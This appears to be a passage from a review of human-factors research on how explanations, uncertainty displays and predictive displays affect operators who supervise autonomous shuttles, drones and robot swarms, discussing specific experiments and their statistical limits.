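Some vehicles send their operator a proposed solution along with the problem. Shuttle 7, stuck behind the delivery van, might request permission to turn into a side street. The operator must then judge the software's plan. If the operator refuses a good plan, the passengers stay stuck behind the van, while approving a bad one may send the shuttle into a street full of market stalls. A transparent display shows the reasons for the plan, its expected results and its uncertainty, so the operator can check the plan instead of guessing whether to trust it.

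### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An agent here is software that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. The model sorts the information an agent can show into three levels, each meant to support the matching level of Endsley's model of situation awareness. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes level 1 as the agent's current state, goals and plans; level 2 as the reasons for its choices, including the constraints it faces; and level 3 as what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

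Suppose a drone is searching a river valley for a missing walker and proposes a new route:

| Level | Question | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the drone trying to do? | Goal: reach the east bank by 15:30. Battery: 46%. Proposal: leave the valley and fly round the north side of the hill. |
| 2 | Why? | Fog in the valley would hide the ground from the camera. The south side of the hill is a no-fly zone. The north side is 2 km longer but clear. |
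| 3 | What should happen? | Arrival at 15:26 with 19% battery, or 12% if the wind picks up. The fog report is 25 minutes old, so the fog may have lifted. |

With level 1 alone, the operator can see that the proposal fits the mission but has to take the detour on trust. Level 2 gives the operator something to check, so if live video from another drone shows a clear valley, the operator can refuse the detour. Level 3 warns that the drone may have too little battery left to fly home. But it also raises a doubt that the operator can't easily resolve, because the age of the fog report doesn't show which route is better. Designers can also draw the expected future as a timeline or a projected path, which can help even when the display gives no reasons.

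Researchers usually compare level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2 together, and all three levels. This shows whether adding information helps, but not whether operators could use the expected results (level 3) without the reasons (level 2).

### What the reviews found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) systematically reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Participants approved or refused the software's proposals, supervised the software, or only monitored it. The overall trend favoured transparency. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload when people answered proposals or supervised. But results varied with the task, the type of software and how closely the explanations were integrated with the main display.

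In one of these experiments, participants with more transparency were better both at accepting correct proposals and at rejecting incorrect ones. A similar experiment also found a higher share of correct responses. There was also some evidence that people started evasive manoeuvres for drones sooner.

The review describes a trend but doesn't estimate the size of the benefit. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) conducted a meta-analysis on the same question. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite both as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding workload.

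Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, found only five studies that had compared levels of transparency. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies further information made it worse. Only one study measured awareness, and Chen, who led the work on the model, co-wrote most of the five. More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia and with ship navigators come from other research groups, which makes the general trend more credible.

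### Better awareness, slower reading

The experiment with navigators gives the most relevant evidence on awareness, because the participants were professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers had first observed 11 navigators and interviewed them about their work, then developed the display in workshops with five.

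More transparent displays improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic, where operators are most likely to need help, generally reduced awareness, but navigators with a more transparent display still understood the system's reasoning well.

However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. A ship's officer may have minutes to spare, but 6 extra seconds of reading per shuttle would make even the second answer late for the shuttle operator with a 60-second limit. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about time-critical uses. Their study tested how well navigators interpreted the system, so it doesn't show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments.

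Boyce and colleagues found much less benefit. Three groups of 15 students watched an icon of an unmanned ground vehicle move across a map. One group saw only the condition of four resources, such as the battery and communications, in green, yellow or red. The second also saw zones that helped or endangered the vehicle, such as rough terrain or possible shelling. The third also saw the expected condition of the resources at the end of the route, and faded colours for uncertain zones.

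| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 37 | 41 |

An overall test found a difference between the groups on the four common questions (p = 0.014), but no pairwise comparison was significant. Workload didn't differ significantly either. The large gap on the "why" question is weak evidence for transparency, because the status-only group had no display of the hazards. Boyce and colleagues considered that question unfair and left it out of the comparison. With 15 people per group, they could also have missed a moderate effect on either measure. The students never had to approve or refuse a plan.

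### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Several experiments have measured such decisions in people managing a mixed group of vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), software recommended a main plan and a backup for every mission, and each participant worked with three levels of transparency. Stowers and colleagues (2020) also varied transparency in a similar task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in both experiments used the automation more accurately when transparency was higher, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

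The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. An explanation can improve one without changing the other, so saying that it helps people judge advice "more accurately" can hide an important difference.

Tatasciore and colleagues measured the two rates separately with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. In each mission, the student had to choose the better of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other conditions could change these values. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The student had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other. In half of the missions, the display showed little more than how important each factor was. In the rest, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender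 rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of how the Recommender had adjusted the values for weather and other conditions.

With the fuller explanation, students accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster, and rated their workload lower. They also reported more trust in the Recommender and rated it more usable. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and were more inclined to agree with the Recommender overall.

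Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found the same pattern and published the averages. High transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%, compared with medium transparency, but had no overall effect on correct rejections. The higher hit rate would matter in a fleet. Suppose that shuttles propose 1,000 detours, 900 good and 100 bad, and that operators catch 80% of the bad ones with either display:

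| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good detours approved | 792 | 846 |
| Good detours refused | 108 | 54 |
| Bad detours refused | 80 | 80 |
| Bad detours approved | 20 | 20 |

The fuller explanation halves the number of needless refusals, so fewer passengers wait unnecessarily, but it does not change the number of shuttles that set off on a bad detour.

A summary score can make this look like an all-round improvement. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias, written c, measures how ready they are to agree, and a more negative value means more agreement:

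d′ = z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here, z converts a share into its position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes 1.17. In the shuttle example, d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.4 even though operators catch no more bad detours, and c falls from −0.17 to −0.36. A company that looks only at d′ might wrongly conclude that its operators had become better at catching the software's mistakes.

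In the 2024 experiment, students could have caught the Recommender's mistakes by checking its graph. The rain symbol was missing if the Recommender had left out the rain, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the rain's effect. But students could find these errors only by comparing the graph with the map and the list of alerts, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook. Finding an error also didn't mean the recommendation was wrong, because a tenth of the correct recommendations contained an error that didn't affect the answer.

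An operator checking a shuttle's proposal has the same difficulty. If the software has failed to detect the market stalls, the operator may read in its explanation that the side street is clear and two minutes faster. To reject the detour, the operator needs a separate source, such as a street camera or a council notice. Showing that source next to the explanation might help more than adding detail about the software's calculations.

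Evidence on how explanations affect people's responses to wrong advice is less consistent than for correct advice. One experiment in van de Merwe's review found that responses to both improved. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from correct advice. Designers can expect explanations to reduce needless refusals, but shouldn't count on them to help operators catch the automation's mistakes.

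The overall benefit to accuracy is also modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) planned the size of its first experiment using the group's earlier results, which suggested a gain of 0.43 standard deviations from high transparency, enough to move an average participant to about the 67th percentile. The paper considers whether operators should choose how much explanation they see. This could spare them reading when a proposal is obviously right, but a bad detour can also look obviously right, leaving the operator no reason to ask for the explanation.

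### Showing uncertainty and confidence

The SAT model places uncertainty at level 3, but experiments have had mixed results on whether seeing it helps operators. According to Bhaskara's review, people in the 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues trusted the software more only when the display included uncertainty. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, displaying reasons and predicted outcomes improved awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

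Operators may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles and found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although operators' performance improved. A company that chose its display by operator preference could therefore pick the one that operators perform worse with.

How operators can use a statement of uncertainty depends on what it refers to. From "It is uncertain how fog will affect the drone's speed", an operator learns which part of the plan to check, while "The software is 60% confident" gives only the likelihood that the whole plan is right. Tatasciore and colleagues tested the second kind by showing about half of their students a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the Recommender was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident"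 meant 60%.

The labels did not improve accuracy, speed or workload overall, though students clearly used them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer and reported more workload. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the full explanation more carefully. They found no sign of this, since the label had much the same effect on students' decisions with or without the fuller explanation.

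When there are only two options, following advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than rejecting it. A student who rejected all of it would be right in only 40% of those missions. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), confidence information made pilots dealing with aircraft icing less likely to follow wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so disagreeing with it was usually a good strategy. A shuttle company should therefore find out how often low-confidence proposals are right before adding a confidence label. If most of them are, a warning colour could make operators refuse more good detours than bad ones.

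### Complacency

Complacency means relying on automation without checking it enough, for example by approving everything without reading the explanations. It is most likely when operators are busy with other tasks and the automation usually works. Explanations might prevent complacency by giving operators something to think about. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that explanations can do this, but that adding one more piece of information can undo the benefit.

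Participants led a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and a ground robot. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or an ambush, software called RoboLeader suggested a different route. Its suggestions were correct 66% of the time. Messages from a commander stated whether the hazard was real, so an attentive participant could tell when to reject a suggestion. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats. One group received only the suggestion, another also received the reason for it, and a third also learned when the information behind it had arrived. Sixty people completed the first experiment, and three others did not because they fell asleep during their sessions.

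Wright and colleagues treated the acceptance of wrong suggestions as the main sign of complacency. In the first experiment, giving the reason for a suggestion reduced complacency. Adding the time of the information brought complacency back, and participants performed worse and were less able to judge when to trust the software. The time was accurate and looked useful, like the age of the fog report in the drone example, but it was ambiguous because participants had no clear rule for deciding what an older report meant for the route.

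These participants saw information about hazards on their current route but not on the alternative. In a second experiment, others saw hazards on both routes. Giving the reason then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. Showing the time of the information again seemed to lead to worse performance and faster decisions, though Wright and colleagues think that fuller knowledge of the surroundings can reduce some of the harm. Individual differences also mattered more. For a fleet, this suggests giving the operator a good map of both routes before adding a sentence about why the software recommends one of them.

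These people may not all have been complacent. An operator may approve a bad route because they trust the software too much or because they can't make sense of the display. The same researchers examined eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They concluded that participants who were given no reasons were probably complacent, but that those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed. A company would need to add a reason for the first kind of operator and remove details for the second.

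*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reports that performance fell and automation bias rose as transparency increased further. It comes from the same team and probably draws on the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

RoboLeader, like the alarms in the earlier experiments, was wrong far more often than the software in a reliable fleet would be. If shuttles proposed a bad detour only once in 200 requests, an operator could approve every request for days without making a mistake, and reading each explanation would seem a waste of time. Explanations that keep operators alert to frequent errors may therefore do much less to help them catch rare ones.

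### Explaining one component or the whole system

The experiments disagree partly because the word "transparency" covers very different displays. It meant coloured zones on a map in the study by Boyce and colleagues, a short text message in the convoy experiments, and a set of bar graphs in the 2024 experiment. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) studied control rooms in nuclear power plants and found that transparency is hard to define neatly in realistic work with experts.

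Tatasciore and colleagues argue that designers can readily explain local automation, which controls one component, but that the effects of making a whole work system transparent are harder to predict because it can change who does what and how a team works together. The review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir also mentions faster responses when the display explained the automation of single components.

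A shuttle's request for one detour is local, so the operator can read the reason, check the street and answer. But if a dispatch system that moves 12 shuttles at once explained every reassignment, operators might start correcting choices that the dispatcher used to handle, and two people could give conflicting instructions. A test in which one person answers one proposal after another would not reveal this problem.

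Most laboratory experiments also present the advice at a fixed moment and wait for the participant to accept or reject it. Experts in realistic simulations more often supervise automation that is already acting, and must decide for themselves whether to intervene. A shuttle that takes its detour without requiring approval does not give the operator a moment to read the explanation.

### Explanations from several vehicles at once

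Several vehicles in a fleet may send explanations at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), using recordings of four drones on a simulated search. When a drone detected mist or a person, it changed its flight and the interface explained why. In some recordings, the drone made an error, such as mistaking an object for a person.

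Seventy-eight crowd workers without drone experience each watched one 90-second video and answered questions about it. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The table gives the crowd workers' results, with workload on a version of NASA-TLX that left out physical demand:

| Video | Mission status understood correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One event, drone wrong | 23% | 66 |
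| One event, drone right | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two events, both drones right | 49% | 74 |

In written answers, 64% of those who saw the brief explanations showed they had understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend giving operators only the information they need for an immediate decision. This fits with both groups' frequent complaints that things happened too fast. But if the crowd workers were spread evenly over the five videos, there were only about 16 per video, and the gap amounts to two or three people. Workload was also high with both kinds of explanation, and the detailed ones didn't raise it. The number of simultaneous events seems to have mattered more than the length of the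 text.

The crowd workers understood much less when a drone was wrong, and five of the seven people with drone experience also believed a person was there when no one was. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened people's bias towards the automation. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because every video contained an explanation, so they had no comparison group that saw the same mistaken drones without one.

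When there was one event, over 80% of the crowd workers looked at the drone's video or mentioned wanting to. When there were two events and one drone was wrong, only about 20% reported viewing both drones' videos. Each extra explanation gives operators another statement to verify, and they may believe those after the first without checking.

To reduce reading, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed the interface to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence fell below a threshold. Otherwise, a short label beside the drone on the map named the event, such as mist, and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower. This saves attention when the drones are right, but a drone can be confident and wrong. In the video with brief explanations, one drone reported mist in clear air with high confidence, so the interface gave no details. Two of the seven experienced viewers noticed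 the mistake.

The detailed version included the video frames behind the drone's decision, so that viewers wouldn't have to look elsewhere on the screen for evidence. A few people looked at these frames instead of the live video. This was quicker, but it meant checking the software's conclusion against the same frames it might have misread, without seeing the rest of the scene.

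## Displays that predict what happens next

An operator may understand why shuttle 7 has turned into a side street and still not realise that shuttle 8 will need help in two minutes. A predictive display shows an estimate of something the operator can't see yet. This can be a future state of the fleet or, if the video arrives late, its present state. Three kinds of estimate matter to a fleet operator:

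| Prediction | Inputs | Calculation | On the screen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a vehicle will be | Position, speed, planned route | Move the vehicle along its route at its current speed | A line or faint marker ahead of the vehicle | The vehicle stops, turns or speeds up |
| When it will need the operator | Deadlines, battery charge, known obstacles | Work out when each task falls due and which ones coincide | A timeline, a countdown or an alert | Something unplanned happens first |
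| What a delayed video feed would show now | The last picture, its age, the vehicle's speed and steering | Add the movement since the camera took the picture | A shifted picture, or an outline drawn over it | Someone changes course after the camera took the picture |

Suppose shuttle 5 is 300 metres from a blocked street and travelling at 5 metres a second. The operator has 60 seconds to reroute it before it gets there. A red light on the way would give the operator more time. But if the shuttle speeds up to 10 metres a second, it arrives after 30 seconds, and an operator who planned to reroute it after 45 seconds is too late.

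Forecasts of when a vehicle will need help can extend much further ahead. If shuttle 2 has 30% of its charge left, uses one percentage point every two minutes and has to return to the depot at 10%, it will need a decision in 40 minutes. If shuttles 4 and 9 will reach 10% in the same minute, the display can mark that minute as busy. The US Army display made a similar forecast for a single ground vehicle, showing students the resources it was expected to have at the end of its route. These calculations cannot predict unexpected events, such as a delivery van blocking a shuttle.

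### Virtual reality and prediction in one experiment

Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, tested whether software could help people follow two drones by pointing out the one that mattered most. The drones searched for fires, dropped water on them and followed an intruder, played by a ground robot. The 24 participants watched replays of missions recorded in a laboratory a year earlier and couldn't give any commands.

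The researchers built four interfaces. Two showed a map on an ordinary screen, and two used a virtual reality headset to put the participant inside a full-scale model of the room. One interface of each type also had what the researchers call a predictive component, which estimated each drone's risk of an accident and its relevance, meaning its share of the mission's importance at that moment. On the ordinary screen, the software opened the details of the more relevant drone and put a warning sign on the map when the risk was high. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more relevant drone, and smoke surrounded a drone in danger.

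An operator watched 16 missions and noted how relevant and how endangered each drone seemed. The researchers trained neural networks on eight of the missions to reproduce these judgements from the drones' data, and tested the networks on the other eight. The networks estimate current relevance and risk, not future values. They picked the wrong drone as more relevant about 12% of the time. They followed the rises and falls in risk but often missed the peaks, which is a serious weakness in a warning.

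Each participant used one ordinary screen and one virtual reality interface, with a different mission for each. The replay froze twice per mission for ten SAGAT questions about where the drones were, what they were doing and where they would go next. The average scores were:

| | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (SAGAT), ordinary screen | 14.91 | 14.33 |
| Awareness (SAGAT), virtual reality | 16.25 | 16.46 |
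| Workload (NASA-TLX total), ordinary screen | 853 | 915 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX total), virtual reality | 638 | 740 |

Virtual reality improved awareness by about 1.7 points, averaged over both versions, and lowered workload by 22%. Both differences were statistically significant. The workload totals aren't on the usual 0-to-100 scale, so they only allow comparisons among the four interfaces.

The headset may not explain all of the difference between the two displays. In virtual reality, each drone carried a small panel with its battery level and current task, so participants could read both drones' details at any time. The ordinary screen gave full details of only one drone at a time, and two participants complained about having to select it. A flat map with the same panels might have reduced the difference. Participants in virtual reality could also hear the drones' rotors.

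Prediction had no significant effect on awareness or workload. Average workload was 7% higher with prediction on the ordinary screen and 16% higher in virtual reality. Roldán and colleagues suspect that people needed training to interpret the cues. Three participants complained about the amount of information on the predictive screen, and three found some of its variables hard to understand. The automatic selection may also have made the questions harder to answer, because a panel that switches to the "relevant" drone hides the other drone's battery level, which participants could be asked about next.

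The experiment was much better suited to detecting an effect of virtual reality than an effect of prediction. Every participant used both kinds of display, but none used the same kind with and without prediction, so testing prediction meant comparing different groups of 12. Even for virtual reality, the researchers put the statistical power at only 30%. They could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm from prediction.

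None of this shows whether participants would have intervened better. They rated their own performance higher in virtual reality on the workload questionnaire, but they only watched and answered questions. With just two drones in a room of about 5 by 7 metres, they had little need for software to direct their attention.

### A forecast of busy periods

Participants did have to act in the experiment from which Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the original report, describes how the four versions of the scheduling aid differed. The four drones had to strike 19 targets within set time windows, and the plan changed seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the busier one.

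| Version | What the operator had |
|---|---|
| Table | Arrival times and deadlines as text |
| Timeline | The same information as coloured bars for each drone, up to 15 minutes ahead |
| Timeline with forecast | Also a highlight on periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and advice on which deadline to postpone |
| Timeline with automatic action | The plain timeline, and software that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

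In the easier session, performance didn't differ significantly between the versions. In the busier one, participants with the forecast did worst and those with automatic action did best, and the difference between these two groups was significant. This surprised the researchers, because the forecast was supposed to help operators prevent overload.

Once participants with the forecast turned to a waiting drone, they dealt with it sooner than participants with the table or the plain timeline. But in the busier session they left more jobs undone: drones spent more time in the queue with the forecast than with automatic action, and more time waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention.

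Mitchell and colleagues blame the highlights, which drew attention to problems many minutes away. Participants who had the table dealt with whatever was about to go wrong, while those who had the forecast tried to improve the whole schedule for all four drones and lost track of what the drones needed at that moment. Following the software's advice could also lead to a chain of repairs, because postponing a deadline always removed the intended conflict but sometimes created another.

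Participants couldn't simply move a deadline. They had to request a delay, and the chance of approval depended on how early they asked:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made 15 minutes before the deadline had an 86% chance of success, one made 5 minutes before had a 49% chance, and one made in the last minute had at most a 12% chance. Participants knew only that it was better to ask early. Many kept asking for the same delay until the last moment, which the researchers attribute to people's tendency to overestimate small chances.

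Asking repeatedly made some sense. An answer took five seconds, so a participant could ask 12 times in the last minute. If the simulation decided each request independently, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 58%. The main drawback was that the other three drones got no attention during that minute.

The forecast also extended too far ahead for a schedule that changed so often. The plan changed 13 times in 30 minutes, so it would change six or seven times, on average, before a busy period 15 minutes away arrived. Participants therefore probably wasted much of the effort they put into fixing those periods. Highlighting only the next few minutes might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test a shorter forecast.

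The results aren't evidence against timelines in general, because participants with the plain timeline answered messages faster than those with the table, which suggests they had more attention to spare. However, they didn't score significantly higher on the mission, and NASA-TLX ratings didn't differ significantly between the four versions. Automatic action worked best largely because it took work away from the operator, so its success isn't evidence that seeing further ahead helps.

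The findings on awareness need particular caution. The researchers asked participants factual questions during the task, but the scores didn't agree with an observer's ratings, and the researchers kept the ratings rather than the scores. The ratings included how long drones waited at targets, how many targets the participant missed through lack of awareness, and how many changes of plan the participant completed. A participant who performed badly would therefore get a poor awareness rating almost by definition.

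Only three people used each version, so one weak participant could have pulled down the result for the forecast. The experiment was also too small to show whether automatic action led to more strikes on the wrong targets. There were eight such strikes, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between versions weren't significant.

### Making up for delayed video

A picture from a vehicle is already old when the operator sees it, because it takes time to record, compress, send and display. If this takes 0.3 seconds and a shuttle is travelling at 10 metres a second, the shuttle is already 3 metres past where the picture was taken.

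The simplest correction assumes that the shuttle has kept the same speed and direction:

position now = position in the picture + speed × delay

The system can calculate the delay from each picture's timestamp and get the speed from the vehicle. The display can then draw an outline of the shuttle 3 metres further along the road, or shift the whole picture to imitate the view from there. With an outline, the operator can still see the original picture and tell it apart from the estimate.

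The operator's command also takes time to travel. If it needs 0.1 seconds to reach the shuttle, the shuttle covers another metre before it can begin to brake. If the operator takes a second to react, that adds 10 metres. In total, the shuttle travels 14 metres between the moment the camera records a hazard and the moment braking starts. The outline can help the operator judge that the shuttle is closer to the hazard than it looks, and so brake earlier, but it doesn't shorten this distance.

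For the shuttle itself, the constant-speed estimate works well over short delays, because a heavy vehicle can't change its speed much in 0.3 seconds. Even if it has been braking hard since the picture was taken, at 4 metres per second squared, it will have travelled 2.8 metres instead of 3. An error in the measured delay matters more. If the network slows down and the picture is 0.5 seconds old rather than 0.3, the outline is 2 metres too far back.

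Pedestrians are much harder to predict. Suppose that the picture shows someone walking along the pavement at 1.5 metres a second. The correction moves this person 0.45 metres further along the pavement. But if they turned towards the road just after the camera took the picture, they are now 0.45 metres closer to the road and no further along. The error is the diagonal between the two points, about 0.6 metres, and it grows with the delay:

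| Delay | Distance the shuttle has moved on | Error for a pedestrian who turned 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.3 s | 3 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 2.1 m |

The error is more dangerous than its size suggests because the corrected display shows the pedestrian safely on the pavement when they may be stepping into the road. The delayed picture is also wrong, but an operator who knows it is old may trust it less than a display meant to show the present.

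*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested a constant-speed prediction with much longer delays. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around an open 100 by 100 metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together.

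Each participant did the task once without a delay, once with a delay, and once with the same delay and a predictive display. In the delayed conditions, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and information took another 10 seconds to come back, so participants saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after giving it. The display drew a lighter shadow 10 metres ahead of each robot, where the robot would be in 20 seconds if it kept its heading and its fixed speed of 0.5 metres a second. After a new command, the prediction stopped at the point where the robots would start to carry it out, because their old headings would no longer apply.

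| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Area covered where targets were common (square metres per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

The delay significantly reduced both results. With the prediction, neither differed significantly from the results without delay, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm. This conclusion is too strong, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance in a group of 21. The averages suggest that prediction recovered about two-thirds of the loss in targets and half of the loss in coverage. The researchers also don't report a test directly comparing the two delayed conditions, which would be the best evidence that the display helped.

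Still, this is a measured improvement in what operators achieved, not just in what they knew. The task suited the method well because the robots moved at a constant speed in an open space without pedestrians, and a robot slightly out of place did no damage. A remote driver usually faces a far shorter delay but has much less room for error, so the size of the benefit doesn't carry over to a shuttle in traffic.

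### Showing how uncertain a prediction is

None of these three displays showed how far off its estimate might be. A robot's shadow looked equally definite whether the robot was steady or about to turn, and a busy period 14 minutes away looked as certain as one in the next minute. A designer could draw a range instead. If a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 metres a second in any direction, after a delay of 0.3 seconds they must be within 0.6 metres of where the picture shows them, so the display could draw a circle with that radius around them.

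Such a range can change what an operator should do. Suppose shuttle 5 is predicted to reach a blocked street in 40 seconds, rerouting it takes 10, and the operator is about to start a 25-second job for another shuttle. By that estimate, the operator can finish the job and reroute shuttle 5 with 5 seconds to spare. But if the estimate could be off by up to 20 seconds, shuttle 5 might reach the street before the operator finishes the first job. Rerouting shuttle 5 first would be safer, if the other shuttle can wait.

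In other cases, the range only gives the operator more to read. For example, the operator doesn't yet need to know whether shuttle 2 will need charging in 35 minutes or 45. On a crowded square, circles around 30 pedestrians could also hide the person stepping into the road.

The experiments on explanations gave mixed results for uncertainty. They were about the automation's plans and reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about shadows, circles and timelines.

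*Still Not Solved* (Rea and Seo, 2022), a review of interfaces for remotely controlled robots, describes a trend towards processing data before showing it, so that operators see a result that is easy to understand. A display could apply this to uncertainty by drawing a pedestrian's circle only when it overlaps the shuttle's path, or by moving shuttle 5 to the top of the list instead of printing "40 seconds, plus or minus 20". The operator would have less to interpret but would depend on the software to decide which uncertainties matter. Researchers would have to compare both forms with a plain prediction, and count needless stops as well as missed hazards.

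### When waiting leads to a better intervention

So far, earlier interventions have generally been better, but robot swarms are an exception. A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate without a central plan, each following simple rules for reacting to its neighbours. The operator usually can't direct a single robot and has to influence the whole group.

In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, each robot misread the operator's heading command by a random amount. Every two seconds, it then changed its target heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Take three robots in a row, in which the outer two can sense only the middle one, and suppose that they start with headings of 60, 90 and 150 degrees:

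| Time after command | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60° | 90° | 150° | 90° |
| 2 s | 75° | 100° | 120° | 45° |
| 4 s | 87.5° | 98.3° | 110° | 22.5° |

The robots in a swarm steadily come closer to agreeing. An operator who sees them drifting apart and sends a correction after two seconds introduces new errors, and the process starts again. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone "neglect benevolence". Neglect time in the fan-out formula rests on the opposite assumption, that a vehicle's performance declines the longer the operator ignores it.

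The experiment supports this idea only in part. Participants sent an average of 27.8 heading commands without delay and 17.8 with it, apparently because they waited to see what each command did. The swarm held together better with the delay, but participants found fewer targets because the delay made the task harder. With both the delay and a predictive display, they sent 18.9 commands, the swarm held together just as well, and they found almost as many targets as without delay. So the display didn't lead people to send more commands, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the other effects of delay.

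Participants could also command the robots to keep a suitable distance from one another. Those who frequently used this command kept the swarm together and covered more ground, but their robots strayed further from the intended heading. Those who seldom used it gave the robots time to agree on a direction but covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so the best time to intervene depends partly on what the operator wants from the swarm.

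The stronger argument for waiting is a proof by Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, that delaying a command can help in a class of systems with linear dynamics. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best time to send the command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, explains that finding this time requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle if the command came at different times.

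In a hypothetical example, a swarm takes 60 seconds to reach a new formation if the operator sends the command immediately. If the operator waits 10 seconds first, the swarm needs only 35 more, for a total of 45. After a 20-second wait it needs 30 more, for a total of 50. Waiting 10 seconds is the fastest of the three, and a display could count down to that moment. The survey suggests an estimate that takes less computation, based on the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the intended direction and how well they are keeping together.

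Nagavalli and colleagues argue that operators need such aids because their own ability to judge the best time is limited. A later experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), had more encouraging results. People decided when to redirect a swarm that was changing from one shape to another, and they could learn to come close to the calculated optimal time. Displays that made it easy to see how far the robots had agreed could improve performance further.

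Such a display shows the present state of the one quantity that determines whether waiting will help, and leaves the prediction to the operator. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, argues similarly that operators can't immediately know when to act without help from the display, but that full information about every robot could overwhelm them. He concludes from his user studies that how a display summarises the swarm significantly affects how well people can interact with it.

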